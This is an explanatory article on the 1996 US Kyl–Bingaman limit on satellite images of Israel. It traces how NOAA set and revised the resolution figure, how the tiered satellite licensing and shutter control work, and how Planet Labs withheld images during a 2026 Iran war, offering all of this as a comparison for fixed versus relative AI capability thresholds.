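# The Kyl–Bingaman limit on satellite images of Israel as a model for AI capability thresholds

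## What the 1996 law says and why Congress passed it

The Kyl–Bingaman Amendment is a 1996 United States law that allows federal agencies to license satellite images of Israel only if the images are no more detailed than those already available from commercial sources. Senators Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, and Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat from New Mexico, sponsored it. Because the limit depends on what other sellers offer, it should loosen as their images improve. People who write rules for artificial intelligence have to choose between a relative limit like this one and a fixed number, and federal agencies have thirty years of experience with the relative limit on satellite images.

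The usual measure of detail in a satellite image is ground sample distance (GSD), the width on the ground of one pixel. A smaller GSD means a more detailed image. At a GSD of 2 metres, each pixel covers 4 square metres, so a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide (8.1 square metres) fills about 2 pixels, too few to show its shape. At 0.4 metres, each pixel covers 0.16 square metres and the same car fills about 50, enough to show its shape. Halving the GSD quadruples the number of pixels because each pixel shrinks in both directions, so a fivefold reduction from 2 metres to 0.4 multiplies the number by 25.

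Those two figures are the ones that matter for Israel. American companies could release images of it at 2 metres for decades and at 0.4 metres from July 2020, according to the space-industry newsletter Payload. The Kyl–Bingaman limit is this figure: the finest GSD at which US-licensed companies may distribute images of Israel. (Politicians and journalists mostly say "resolution" and mean roughly the same thing.)

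### The licensing system before 1996

The amendment works through licences that American satellite operators already needed. A 1984 law, in its title on the *Licensing of Private Remote-Sensing Space Systems*, had authorised the Secretary of Commerce to license private remote sensing systems, which observe the Earth from space. Congress replaced that law with the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992*. Under section 202, nobody subject to US jurisdiction may operate a private remote sensing satellite without a licence, directly or through a subsidiary. The 1992 Act was meant to help the industry. President George H. W. Bush (1992), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, welcomed its simpler licensing process and its removal of unnecessary restrictions on privately gathered data.

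The new law did not settle how good an image a private company could sell. The Clinton administration addressed this in a March 1994 presidential directive, *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*. According to the accompanying memorandum, the government had not previously encouraged private systems that would sell high-quality images. But the American lead was shrinking. Russia, France, China and Japan already had space industries, and the memorandum listed Israel among the countries developing one. The Commerce Department expected a market of $5 billion to $15 billion by the end of the century, and licence applications were accumulating.

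The directive divided the work among three departments. Commerce issues the licences, and its agency NOAA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, writes the detailed rules. The Secretary of Defense judges when national security is at risk, and the Secretary of State does the same for foreign policy and international obligations. At those times Commerce may order an operator to limit what it collects or distributes, a power now known as shutter control. If the secretaries disagree, any of them can appeal to the president. The departments disagreed about whether the 1992 Act still allowed Commerce to grant a licence, or let a company use one, after Defense or State had set conditions. According to the memorandum to President Clinton, the directive was not meant to resolve this.

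Under the 1994 policy, officials would also look favourably on systems whose capabilities "are available or are planned for availability in the world marketplace", according to the fact sheet the White House released with its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1994). A company that wanted to sell something better than its rivals could still apply for a licence. Two years later, Congress turned much the same comparison into a limit on images of Israel.

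### Section 1064, phrase by phrase

The amendment became section 1064 of Public Law 104-201, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1997. Its full text, in Congress's *Conference Report on H.R. 3230*, is about ninety words long and has two clauses, one covering private companies and the other the government's own archives.

The first clause restricts what a department or agency may "license", so the prohibition binds the government and applies to companies only through the conditions of their licences. It does not apply to a French or Korean operator that needs no American licence.

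"Collection or dissemination" covers both taking a picture and passing it on. On a strict reading, an American commercial satellite should not photograph Israel in fine detail even if the image never leaves the company. In practice, officials have emphasized dissemination. *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020), a briefing to NOAA's advisory committee, described the amendment as a restriction on disseminating images. The collector or seller must be a "non-Federal entity", so the limit does not apply to American military and intelligence satellites.

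The law uses the phrase "with respect to Israel" without defining Israel's borders. This matters in practice because the limit has also applied to Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories such as Gaza, as Michigan Public (2023) reported.

The law requires the images to be "no more detailed or precise" than others on sale. It gives no number and does not mention ground sample distance (GSD) or any other unit. Officials chose GSD as the measure, and it is a reasonable one for "detailed". It fits "precise" less well, because that word could equally refer to how accurately an image places a building on the map. GSD also does not measure how often a satellite passes overhead or how soon a buyer gets the picture, both of which would matter to somebody planning an attack.

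The last phrase, "available from commercial sources", has been the hardest to apply. It does not include the word "foreign", but officials read it as meaning foreign sources, as the title of NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) shows. Under this reading, American companies can match the best foreign image on the market but can never be the first to offer a better one. If American sellers also counted, one American company lawfully selling sharper images of Israel would free all the others to do so.

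The statute also names no official to decide what is available and sets no date for reviewing that decision. It does not specify whether "available" means one image in a catalogue or a steady supply that anyone can order. The Commerce Department later filled part of this gap with what amounts to an availability finding, a formal decision on how much detail non-US sellers already offer.

The second clause applies the same comparison to images that the government might "declassify or otherwise release". Kyl talked about old spy photographs first when he introduced the amendment, although this clause looks like an afterthought next to the commercial rule.

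### What the sponsors wanted

In February 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of pictures from Corona, Argon and Lanyard, three early American reconnaissance programmes. The order covered more than 860,000 images from 1960 to 1972, according to *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception* by Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network that opposes the amendment. Kyl told the Senate on 26 June 1996 that the Corona pictures showed Israeli air bases and scientific installations at a resolution of 2 metres (Congressional Record, 1996). Because such sites do not move, an enemy could use a decades-old photograph to aim a missile or plan a terrorist attack.

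Bingaman was more concerned with new satellites. In 1994 he and Kyl learned that an American firm, Eyeglass, planned a ground station in Riyadh with a Saudi partner that could distribute detailed images of Israel across the Middle East. More than sixty senators signed a letter against the plan. In May 1995 the firm, by then renamed Orbimage, agreed to leave Israel out of its viewing area and to fit the satellite with a technical block, and the Commerce Department let the rest of the deal go ahead. Kyl said the company had volunteered, but Bingaman's account, which includes letters from Congress and a licence at stake, suggests that it acted under pressure.

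The arrangement bound only one company, and others were planning satellites with a GSD as fine as 1 metre. Israel had spent a year asking for the same protection under their licences. Bingaman told the Senate that Israel, outnumbered by its potential enemies, relied on superior quality, and that part of this advantage came from controlling its airspace, which kept them from finding its critical defence sites. The superpowers could photograph Israel from orbit, but the United States had not shared its pictures with Israel's foes, whereas a commercial operator would sell them. Bingaman said that industry and the Commerce Department were resisting Israel's requests, while many in the national security agencies wanted to extend the Orbimage policy. The 1994 directive had left the same disagreement unresolved.

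Neither senator promised that the protection would last. Bingaman spoke of preserving Israel's edge "as long as possible" and thought that excluding Israel "for the next decade or so" would do American firms no harm. This is an argument for delay, and a limit based on what the market offers suits it well enough, because American companies hold back only until someone else sells comparable images.

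The senators and the Commerce Department already disagreed about what foreign sellers offered. The department maintained that Russia had 2-metre images on the market. Kyl replied that the Russians had shown willingness to sell them, but he had seen no evidence of a sale, and that France still restricted images from its SPOT satellites to 5 metres. If the department was right, 2-metre images were already commercially available, and the amendment would not have blocked the 2-metre Corona pictures that Kyl gave as the reason for it. Kyl preferred an agreement with France and Russia on what all three countries would release. Without one, the United States could keep its limits only as long as France and Russia also restricted their images.

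### What changed before it became law

The Senate adopted the amendment that day along with others that both parties' managers had cleared. Nobody spoke against it, and it passed by voice vote, as Aviation Week reported in *Senate provision stops sale of high resolution imagery of Israel*. The Senate version was broader than the final law in two ways. It covered Israel and any other country or area the president designated, and it compared American images with those "routinely available" from commercial sources.

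The House and Senate members who reconciled the two defence bills removed the president's power to add other countries and the word "routinely". Aviation Week's headline was *Conferees water down provision on sale of spy-quality imagery*, which seems fair. Without "routinely", an image that a seller offers only occasionally might be enough to loosen the limit. The other deletion made the law narrower and stranger. Bingaman had mentioned South Korea and Bosnia, where American troops were serving, as places that might need similar treatment, but the final text named only Israel. No American statute protects any other country in this way. Matt Korda, an imagery analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out to Michigan Public that the restriction does not even cover the United States.

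The House approved the whole defence bill by 285 to 132 on 1 August 1996, according to Voteview's record of House Vote 1263. It became law on 23 September, and the U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes* now reproduce section 1064 beneath the general licensing provision. When Congress relaxed the reporting rules for satellite companies in 1998, Kyl secured an assurance from Senator John McCain that companies would still have to report any agreement allowing images of Israel. The assurance is printed in the Congressional Record under *Commercial Space Act of 1998*.

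### The case against it

Representative Robert Walker of Pennsylvania made the fullest objection. He voted for the defence bill but criticised this part of it in a speech in the Congressional Record (1996). He complained that Congress had held no hearings and that the new rule did nothing for Israeli security, because aircraft in international airspace could already photograph Israel in finer detail than the licensed satellites would, and the amendment did not restrict them. The government had also issued nine licences, some for images as detailed as 1 metre, without any restriction on Israel. Walker took this to mean that officials had considered a restriction and found it unnecessary. He also noted that section 1064 applied only to future licences, so on his reading it would not cover the companies closest to launching.

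Walker argued more broadly that existing law already allowed Washington to restrict American satellites when security required it. If American firms lost ground to French, Russian, Chinese, Indian or Brazilian competitors, that control would pass to governments less concerned about Israel's safety. He also argued that sudden rule changes would scare investors away from a young industry. He suspected that Israel stood to gain commercially, since the head of its space agency had just spoken of entering the market with German and Ukrainian partners.

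Bingaman answered the commercial objection by saying that most of the Earth's surface would remain open to American firms, and he dismissed as "hogwash" a Space News editorial predicting the industry's collapse. Neither he nor Walker estimated what images of Israel were worth, so the record does not settle who was right about the money. Walker had the stronger argument about control. The amendment could restrict American companies, but it could not stop a foreign company from selling sharper images, and once one did, the amendment's own test would loosen the limit on American companies too.

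### Fixed and relative thresholds

Congress had a simpler option. Al-Shabaka recounts that Israeli officials were reportedly lobbying the Clinton administration for a 3-metre limit on every commercial provider covering Israel. That would have been a fixed threshold, a legal limit stated as a number that stays the same until someone changes it. A company can quickly check its product against a fixed threshold, but the threshold doesn't adjust when competitors' products change. Section 1064 is a relative threshold, a legal limit defined by what others already offer, so it should move with the market. It needs no amendment when technology improves, but someone has to keep monitoring the market and act on what they find.

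In AI policy, a capability threshold is a level of model ability at which legal duties or restrictions begin. One example is the ability to break into a well-defended computer network unaided. Legislators can write a fixed threshold, defined by a score on a test, or a relative one, defined by comparison with what other developers' models can already do.

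## How officials set the number, and why it stayed at 2 metres for 22 years

The limit in section 1064 is supposed to follow the market, but a satellite company has to know on any given day what it may sell, so the Commerce Department publishes a number in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Since 1998 it has changed the number once, from 2 metres to 0.4 metres in July 2020.

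### From evidence to licence

NOAA's *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2006) sets out the procedure. NOAA promised to review foreign images of Israel every year, or more often if warranted. It invited licensees and the public to send evidence but gave them no way to force a review. The Commerce Department would then publish its finding on what images were available, and the figure in that finding would bind every licensed company.

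NOAA's licensing office does the research, and its director, Tahara Dawkins, signed the findings of 2018 and 2020. Before the 2020 change became final, the office also had to notify the State Department and the relevant congressional committees, as SpaceNews reported.

Under a standard licence condition in the current regulations, licensees may not disseminate images of Israel finer than the resolution "most recently specified" in the Federal Register. One notice therefore changes every licence at once. But if the department publishes nothing, the last number stays in force however much foreign images have improved, so the relative threshold works like a fixed one between notices.

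Companies may still photograph Israel in full detail but reduce the detail before they sell the images, according to a note in the minutes of NOAA's *22nd Meeting of the ACCRES Committee* (2017). Under the 2006 procedure, applicants had to explain how they would withhold the finer images, and licensees had to report every quarter on the estimated ground sample distance of the images of Israel they collected and distributed.

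### The test for foreign images

NOAA decided in 2006 that foreign images would count only if they were "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities from non-U.S. sources". It took the idea from export control, where the Secretary of Commerce can find that a product has "foreign availability" only if a comparable foreign product is available in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. NOAA said it was applying the same approach, but it left effectiveness out of its wording.

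That omission matters because Kyl's main worry was fixed sites such as air bases, for which an attacker may need only one good picture. A few foreign sales might be enough to show that the limit no longer kept such pictures from an enemy, but under NOAA's test, a small number of sales is a reason to keep the limit.

Each qualifier gives officials a separate reason to wait. "Readily" lets them discount images that take some effort to buy, and "consistently" lets them discount a source that might stop supplying them. "Sufficient quantities" requires a supply of some size, though NOAA has never given a figure. "Non-U.S." excludes the companies that led the market. By 2000, images of the rest of the world from the American satellite IKONOS were on sale at 0.82 metres. A foreign image has to meet all of these conditions before the limit changes, and officials face no deadline for changing it.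 NOAA's wording also restores much of what Congress removed when it deleted "routinely" from the Senate's version of the amendment.

### Two metres, and the satellites that beat it

NOAA first accepted a limit of 1 metre, in November 1996, because officials considered Russia's 2-metre film images equal in quality to 1-metre digital ones. In July 1998 the State and Commerce departments changed the limit to 2 metres because they found no "readily and reliably available" commercial images at 1 metre. This history comes from *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* (Zerbini and Fradley, 2018), the most detailed outside study of the limit.

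Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley were archaeologists at Oxford working on EAMENA, a project that uses satellite images to find and monitor threatened sites across the Middle East and North Africa. They traced the history of the rule, collected the specifications of non-US satellites and mapped how much of Israel and the Palestinian territories each had photographed. They also checked what Google Earth displayed and asked two American retailers for images.

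| Satellites | First launch | GSD recorded | GSD as sold | Area covered by 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pléiades (France) | 2011 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | All of Israel and the Palestinian territories |
| Kompsat-3 (South Korea) | 2012 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | All of both |
| Deimos-2 (Spain) | 2014 | 1 m | 0.75 m | 26% of Israel, 44% of the West Bank |
| Kompsat-3A (South Korea) | 2015 | 0.55 m | 0.4 m | 6% of Israel, 16% of the Palestinian territories |
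| TripleSat (UK and China) | 2015 | 1 m | 0.8 m | Nearly all of both |

Sellers quote finer resolutions than the satellites record because software resamples the images into smaller pixels. Resampling can make an image easier to read, but it adds no new detail about the ground. Even before resampling, every satellite in the table recorded images at resolutions much finer than 2 metres. On this evidence, the 2-metre limit was out of date from 2012, so about eight of its 22 years are hard to defend.

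A sharper foreign satellite doesn't move the limit unless its images are sold commercially. In 2011 newspapers expected Turkey's Göktürk-2 to break the limit, and one blogger thought its images would let American companies match their resolution. Zerbini and Fradley pointed out that the Göktürk satellites were military, so their images would never reach the market.

The first retailer contacted refused to sell Pléiades images of the Palestinian territories, then agreed after some unspecified checks. The second insisted that it could not sell Pléiades images finer than 2 metres, but offered more detailed Kompsat-3A images of the same area. Both retailers were free to sell both kinds of image. Following the 2-metre limit had become a habit in the trade, even among sellers it did not bind.

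### The review that changed nothing

NOAA had promised annual reviews, but Zerbini and Fradley found only a brief mention of one, in 2007, which left the limit unchanged. They thought NOAA had never had the money or staff to regulate such a fast-growing industry. They also doubted that American operators would gain enough from a change to risk a political fight over Israel.

In August 2017 the licensing office told its advisory committee that two companies had supplied evidence of foreign images finer than 2 metres, and that it was reviewing the limit. The Oxford archaeologists had emailed the regulator that March and received no reply, Fradley (2020) recalled in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*.

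In October 2018, NOAA kept the limit at 2 metres in its *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery*. It accepted that foreign companies were capturing finer images, but said that very little of this material was for sale and that customers had to apply to buy it. Licence terms often stopped even successful applicants from passing the images on.

The last reason is weak because the statute's test is whether images are available from commercial sources, and it doesn't mention a buyer's right to share them. The other two are harder to judge. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel* criticized NOAA for publishing no detailed account of its method. The Oxford team's trouble with retailers supports the claim that buying was difficult, but part of that difficulty came from sellers who wrongly believed the limit applied to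 them. If NOAA met similar refusals and counted them, its evidence for keeping the limit came partly from the limit itself.

Fradley was dismayed. The review had taken more than a year, though he and Zerbini had assembled their case in two weeks. He turned to Al-Shabaka, whose staff could attend the advisory committee's meetings in the United States. At the June 2019 meeting, Mimi Kirk pressed officials about the review's failings, and they acknowledged that another would follow in 2020.

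### The 2020 study

Sarah Brothers, an analyst in the licensing office, presented the new review on 25 June 2020. She had started by counting satellites. Twelve commercial entities in eight foreign countries were operating optical imagers with a resolution finer than 2 metres and selling the images. Thirteen foreign nations ran imagers of this quality for both civilian and military use, and about half of them offered the data commercially. More than 20 further satellites and constellations were planned, in development or awaiting launch.

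She then tested whether a customer could buy such images of Israel. The office contacted 16 operators and resellers. Five sold images of Israel finer than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave an unclear answer or none. The office also collected 12 sample images. Three were black-and-white, three were in several colour bands, and six were "pansharpened", meaning software had combined a sharp black-and-white image with a coarser colour one.

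Each sample went through two independent resolution analyses. The measured resolutions ranged from 4 metres for a colour image to 0.4 metres for a pansharpened one, and differed from the advertised figures by 5.8 centimetres on average and 9.8 centimetres at most. For an image sold at 0.4 metres, an error of 5.8 centimetres would be about a seventh of a pixel's width, so the sellers' claims were close enough to use.

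On 21 July the department published the new limit of 0.4 metres, the finest resolution among the samples. NOAA said that multiple commercial sources readily and consistently offered images of Israel at that resolution. The new limit also applied to images already in company archives.

The evidence for dropping the 2-metre limit was strong, but the evidence for replacing it with 0.4 metres was weaker. Brothers did not report how many of the five sellers or 12 samples reached that resolution. The office bought no images because sellers supplied free samples as representative of what they offered over Israel. Those samples do not show that an ordinary customer could order the same images. The only 0.4-metre product in Zerbini and Fradley's survey came from Kompsat-3A, whose sensor records at 0.55 metres. If the decisive sample was a similar product, the limit on American companies is based partly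 on a foreign seller's image processing.

NOAA also did not explain how many sellers are enough. Five out of 16 were enough for NOAA in 2020, but it gave no comparable count for 2018. Brothers told the committee that foreign images had become easier to obtain since 2018, often through resellers. This probably explains part of the reversal. Better research may also have contributed, since Fradley found that Brothers engaged with the Oxford findings.

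### Foreign limits and American resellers

Following the 2018 study, Brothers did not count images as readily and consistently available if they came from a country whose government restricts sales by resolution. This makes some sense, because a government that can block sales makes the supply unreliable. Read literally, though, the rule has an odd result, because it excludes every image from such a country. If a government capped sales at 0.5 metres, its companies' 1-metre images would not count, even though anyone could buy them.

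The exclusion also means that when a foreign government restricts its own sellers, they no longer count as evidence, which helps keep the American limit in place. This happens even without the agreement that Kyl had wanted with France and Russia.

By contrast, an American company that resells images without operating a satellite needs no licence, so it can buy a detailed image of Israel from a foreign operator and sell it to a customer in the United States without restriction. Before July 2020, an American reseller could therefore sell a Korean image at 0.4 metres, while an American satellite operator could not sell its own at 1 metre. American operators lost business because of the limit, even though American customers could still buy detailed images.

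### Who paid for the delay, and the case for caution

The limit directly hindered EAMENA, which received funding in 2016 to train archaeologists and heritage workers from the Palestinian territories and five other countries. In places such as Jordan and Tunisia, they could use images at about 0.5 metres, which have 16 times as many pixels for the same area as images at 2 metres. New buildings and spreading farmland show up at 2 metres, but Zerbini and Fradley found that looters' pits and small encroachments appear only below 1 metre. Looters could therefore empty a Palestinian site without leaving any visible sign on the free maps that the project relied on.

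Human rights researchers had the same trouble with damaged buildings. Al-Shabaka argued that blurred images made it much harder to measure the destruction in Gaza from the fighting of 2008–9, 2012 and 2014. Foreign images partly made up for this. UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite analysis centre, used Pléiades images for its 2014 damage study, but the Pléiades archive begins in 2012. For earlier years, the best commercial image was often an American one that the operator had coarsened before sale, so it mattered a great deal to researchers that the 2020 change also covered archived images.

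An Israeli Defence Ministry official warned that terrorist groups could use clearer images to pinpoint military and civilian infrastructure, according to Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020). NPR's *The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country* (2023) quotes Amnon Harari, who headed Israel's space programmes, as saying it was "always preferable to be seen blurred, rather than precisely".

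The best argument for NOAA's caution is that making images harder to get offers some protection. An armed group may lack the money or the cover to get through a foreign seller's application process, and an image that only approved customers can buy is less useful to it than one on a free website. On this view, "readily" belongs in the test. Such obstacles do much less to stop a state or a group backed by one, and NPR noted that Iran's imaging satellites were one possible source for Hamas. Israel had also weakened the argument, because its mapping agency published good-quality images of its territory online, according to the University of Oxford. NOAA did not weigh these risks in its 2018 or 2020 notice. The statute's test depends only on what is for sale, so officials who worried about security had to express that worry as a finding about the market.

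### One number for every instrument

Brothers described the limit as "instrument agnostic", so it covers radar as well as cameras. A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes, which lets it work at night and through cloud. However, all 12 samples behind the 0.4-metre figure were optical.

Two months before the new limit appeared, the Commerce Department wrote in its May 2020 licensing rule that some foreign competitors were already selling radar data at 0.24 metres, which is finer than the new limit. The comparison is inexact because radar engineers measure resolution by "impulse response", roughly how far a single point spreads in the image, rather than by GSD. The department did not say whether those sales included images of Israel. If they did, a separate finding for radar could have led to a looser limit.

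The American radar company Umbra has released a 16-centimetre image of a pineapple-garden maze in Honolulu, which appeared in Defense Daily's *NOAA Eliminates Certain Restrictions on Commercial Remote Sensing Companies*. For the same area, that is about six times as many pixels as it may release of Israel. Umbra's Joe Morrison explained in Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* that the company also treats a whole picture of Gaza, Lebanon or Egypt as restricted if one corner includes Israel. He saw "absolutely no upside" in testing the rule.

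The single 0.4-metre limit may be too generous for some instruments. NOAA lists foreign capabilities by type of instrument, and at the end of 2022 it put foreign night-time images at 0.7 metres and video at 0.9 metres (NOAA, 2023). An American company could therefore release night-time images or video of Israel at a finer resolution than the foreign equivalents, unless another licence condition stopped it. Separate limits would fit the statute's comparison better, but NOAA, which has struggled to keep one finding up to date, would then have to maintain several.

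### The limit in late 2026

The 0.4-metre limit very probably still applies. As of August 2026, the licensing regulations tied the condition to the latest figure in the Federal Register, and the July 2020 notice appears to be the latest. The Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024) lists the amendment among the licensing office's legal authorities.

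Foreign companies have since introduced sharper imaging. In October 2024 the Finnish radar company ICEYE introduced an imaging mode with a resolution of 25 centimetres (RadarDaily, 2024). Airbus's Pléiades Neo satellites, first launched in 2021, take optical images at about 30 centimetres. Neither fact settles the legal question, because NOAA would still have to find that customers can readily and consistently buy images of Israel at such resolutions. In 2020 it knew of a few foreign sources with resolutions finer than 0.4 metres but decided that they did not yet meet that standard.

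In 2020 NOAA promised to review its finding "routinely" as new information arrived, a looser commitment than the annual review of 2006. It also asked the public to send evidence of finer images. An American company could buy a 30-centimetre foreign image of Israel and take it to NOAA, as Morrison suggested, but its competitors would benefit equally from any relaxation of the limit.

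## How other satellite limits expire, and what replaced resolution in wartime

The Israel limit is unusual even within American satellite licensing. In May 2020, two months before it set the 0.4-metre figure, the Commerce Department dropped nearly all its other permanent limits on what licensed satellites may record. The remaining extra conditions depend on what other sellers offer, and the strictest have an end date.

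The department had first planned something closer to a fixed threshold. Its 2019 draft sorted satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups by a list of technical criteria. Companies objected that almost every commercial satellite would be high-risk and that a list written into a regulation was too rigid. In the May 2020 rule, officials explained that they had considered loosening the criteria but expected to have to revise them repeatedly as foreign competitors improved. They decided to compare each satellite with the market instead. In 2006, when the department had last rewritten its rules, there were roughly 29 foreign imaging systems. It estimated that foreign operators had launched or planned more than 250 since then.

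### Three tiers

Under the current licensing regulations (Part 960), Commerce puts each private satellite system in one of three tiers. The tier depends on whether anyone already offers data "substantially the same" as the data the system can collect, and whether any of those suppliers operate without an American licence.

| Tier | Who already offers comparable data | Conditions on the licence |
|---|---|---|
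| 1 | Someone outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | Basic conditions, including the Israel limit |
| 2 | Only US-licensed operators | Basic conditions, plus shutter control and the owner's consent before taking detailed pictures of another satellite |
| 3 | Nobody | Everything in Tier 2, plus any temporary conditions that Defense or State requires |

The tiers reflect what an American restriction could achieve. Restricting an American company only sends the customer abroad if a foreign company sells comparable images, but an order to all American licensees can cut off the supply if they are the only suppliers. The Israel limit is an exception because it applies in every tier, including Tier 1, where Commerce has accepted that the customer can buy elsewhere.

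"Substantially the same" means that one product is a market substitute for another. Officials weigh resolution, the colour bands an instrument records, how often it can photograph the same place, the time of day it passes over and any restrictions a foreign government imposes. This comparison is fuller than the single resolution figure used for Israel, but harder for a company to predict. Officials judge a satellite by what its instrument can do, so one able to record at 1 metre counts as a 1-metre system even if its owner intends to sell only 5-metre images.

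The test for "available" is close to the one for Israel, except that free data from a foreign government, such as images from Europe's Copernicus satellites, can count towards a tier. The Israel limit depends only on commercial sources.

An American satellite that records short-wave infrared images at 10 metres belongs in Tier 2 if only other American satellites can match it. Once a foreign operator offers comparable images, Commerce can move the American satellite to Tier 1, where its owner no longer has to obey shutter-control orders. It then stays there, even if the foreign operator later closes.

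In its 2020 explanation, the department described this movement as automatic, but the regulations require the Secretary of Commerce to decide that comparable data exist and to notify the company in writing. A satellite can stay in too high a tier because nobody has made that finding, which is also why the Israel limit stayed at 2 metres. The Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs FAQ's* asks companies to submit evidence of comparable data through an online form. Companies can also request a change to their licence. Commerce must normally answer within 60 days, and companies can appeal a refusal.

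### Conditions with an end date

When Commerce puts a system in Tier 3, the Defense and State departments have 21 days to name any temporary conditions they want. Each condition can last up to a year, starting when the company first delivers data good enough for officials to judge the system or when Defense or State obtains comparable data elsewhere, whichever comes first. This gives officials time to study real images before the condition expires.

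Ninety days before a condition expires, Commerce notifies the Departments of Defense and State. If either wants an extension, it has 30 days to request one and must justify the restriction again. The company must be told of the request at least 60 days before the condition expires. Commerce can grant two extensions of up to a year each, for a total of three years. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can request more time, and neither may delegate the request. The regulations don't limit how many times a secretary may ask, so a condition could in principle last indefinitely if a secretary kept requesting extensions.

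A temporary condition ends if officials do nothing, whereas the limit on images of Israel stays at the old number. This difference matters more than the quality of the review, because the review of temporary conditions is fairly weak. Commerce must consider whether the risk is "specific and compelling", whether the condition would work and whether the government could protect itself in some other way, but it must accept the judgement of Defense or State on each question unless it takes the dispute to a higher level. Commerce can check that a condition is lawful, but the deadline protects the company more.

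### Umbra's 16-centimetre image

The Commerce Department cited radar as an example of what had gone wrong. In 2020 it still limited American radar licensees to a resolution of 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors offered 0.24 metres. The new rule removed the permanent radar limits, although a system with a new capability could still receive temporary ones.

Umbra's conditions lapsed in 2023, three years after the rule took effect, and the company then published its 16-centimetre picture of the Honolulu maze. That resolution is finer than the best foreign figure the department had cited in 2020, and gives a little over twice as many pixels for the same area. Umbra did not have to show that a foreign company had already reached that resolution, but the Israel limit still applied to its satellites.

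The satellite industry had complained for years that the government refused to allow better products until foreign competitors caught up. The department largely conceded the point in 2020. It wrote that even if it relaxed each limit as soon as a foreign rival drew level, American companies were "guaranteed to be no better than tied for first place". It also thought strict licences had probably driven some operators overseas, which helped create the foreign competition that made the licences ineffective.

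The security argument for limits was also serious, and the department accepted part of it. Early restrictions largely worked because American companies were often the only source of the images. A new kind of sensor also reaches the market before the armed forces have worked out how to hide from it. The temporary conditions are a compromise that gives the government one to three years to change how it protects its bases and operations. After that, it has to accept the sensor's use, since foreign companies will probably have the same technology by then anyway.

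### Shutter control and the 2001 purchase

Shutter control deals with emergencies, so it temporarily limits images of a place and need not involve resolution. The regulations call such an order a limited-operations directive. Neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State may delegate the decision to require one. The order should cover the smallest area and the shortest period necessary. Before prohibiting images, officials must consider milder measures, such as delaying the images or reducing their quality. A Secretary of Commerce who disagrees must still impose the order while the White House settles the dispute.

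The government has never formally used this power, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's investigation *Blind Spots* (2026). When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, only one commercial satellite could photograph the country in high resolution. The Pentagon bought all its available imaging time there.

Buying the images had clear advantages over banning them. No secretary had to sign a finding about a specific threat, and the company was paid for a restriction that an order would have imposed without payment. But the method worked only because there was a single seller. By 2020 more than 40 countries besides the United States had imaging satellites, and the Pentagon could not have bought all their images. The spread of foreign satellites also weakened shutter control, which has not applied to Tier 1 satellites since 2020.

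### Planet Labs and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf. Reporters covering the first days of the war relied heavily on Planet Labs, a Californian company whose fleet of more than two hundred satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. On 6 March, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours.

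Within a week, Planet had lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*. The stated aim was to stop adversaries from using the images to attack the United States and its allies. On 4 April, Planet told customers that it would withhold images of the region until the war ended, including those taken since 9 March, according to the Reuters report *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026).

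Planet kept taking, downloading and storing images but used software to block customers from seeing them, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Customers could still request particular images, which Planet released case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

In early July the company reopened much of the archive. Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026) put the release at about 250,000 images. They included images of almost 800 places in Iran, according to InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026), which relayed a BBC report.

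Planet had restored only some of its Middle East images by 11 November, according to a summary in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). That day, the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs published an opinion piece in the New York Times about the restrictions, which had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Other outlets repeated the story over the next three weeks, most recently NEWSru.co.il in *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) on 2 December, but they reported no new restrictions.

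Columbro (2026), in *Se si spengono i satelliti*, wrote in late November that newspapers had been getting fewer and worse satellite images since the start of the war. As of early December 2026, much of Planet's archive appears to be open again and some areas remain restricted, though the exact boundary is unclear.

### A request instead of an order

Planet told its customers that the government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold the images "voluntarily". No public record shows that a secretary issued a directive, although SatNews described the hold as shutter control. The Pentagon declined to comment on whether it had asked companies to restrict images, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

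Vantor, the large American operator formerly called Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's email. Officials may have seen no need to ask, because Vantor already had its own wartime restrictions on who can order new images, or buy existing ones, of areas where American and allied forces are operating or where adversaries are attacking. Vantor released some pictures early in the war, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, but within days its occasional releases of images from the Gulf stopped as well.

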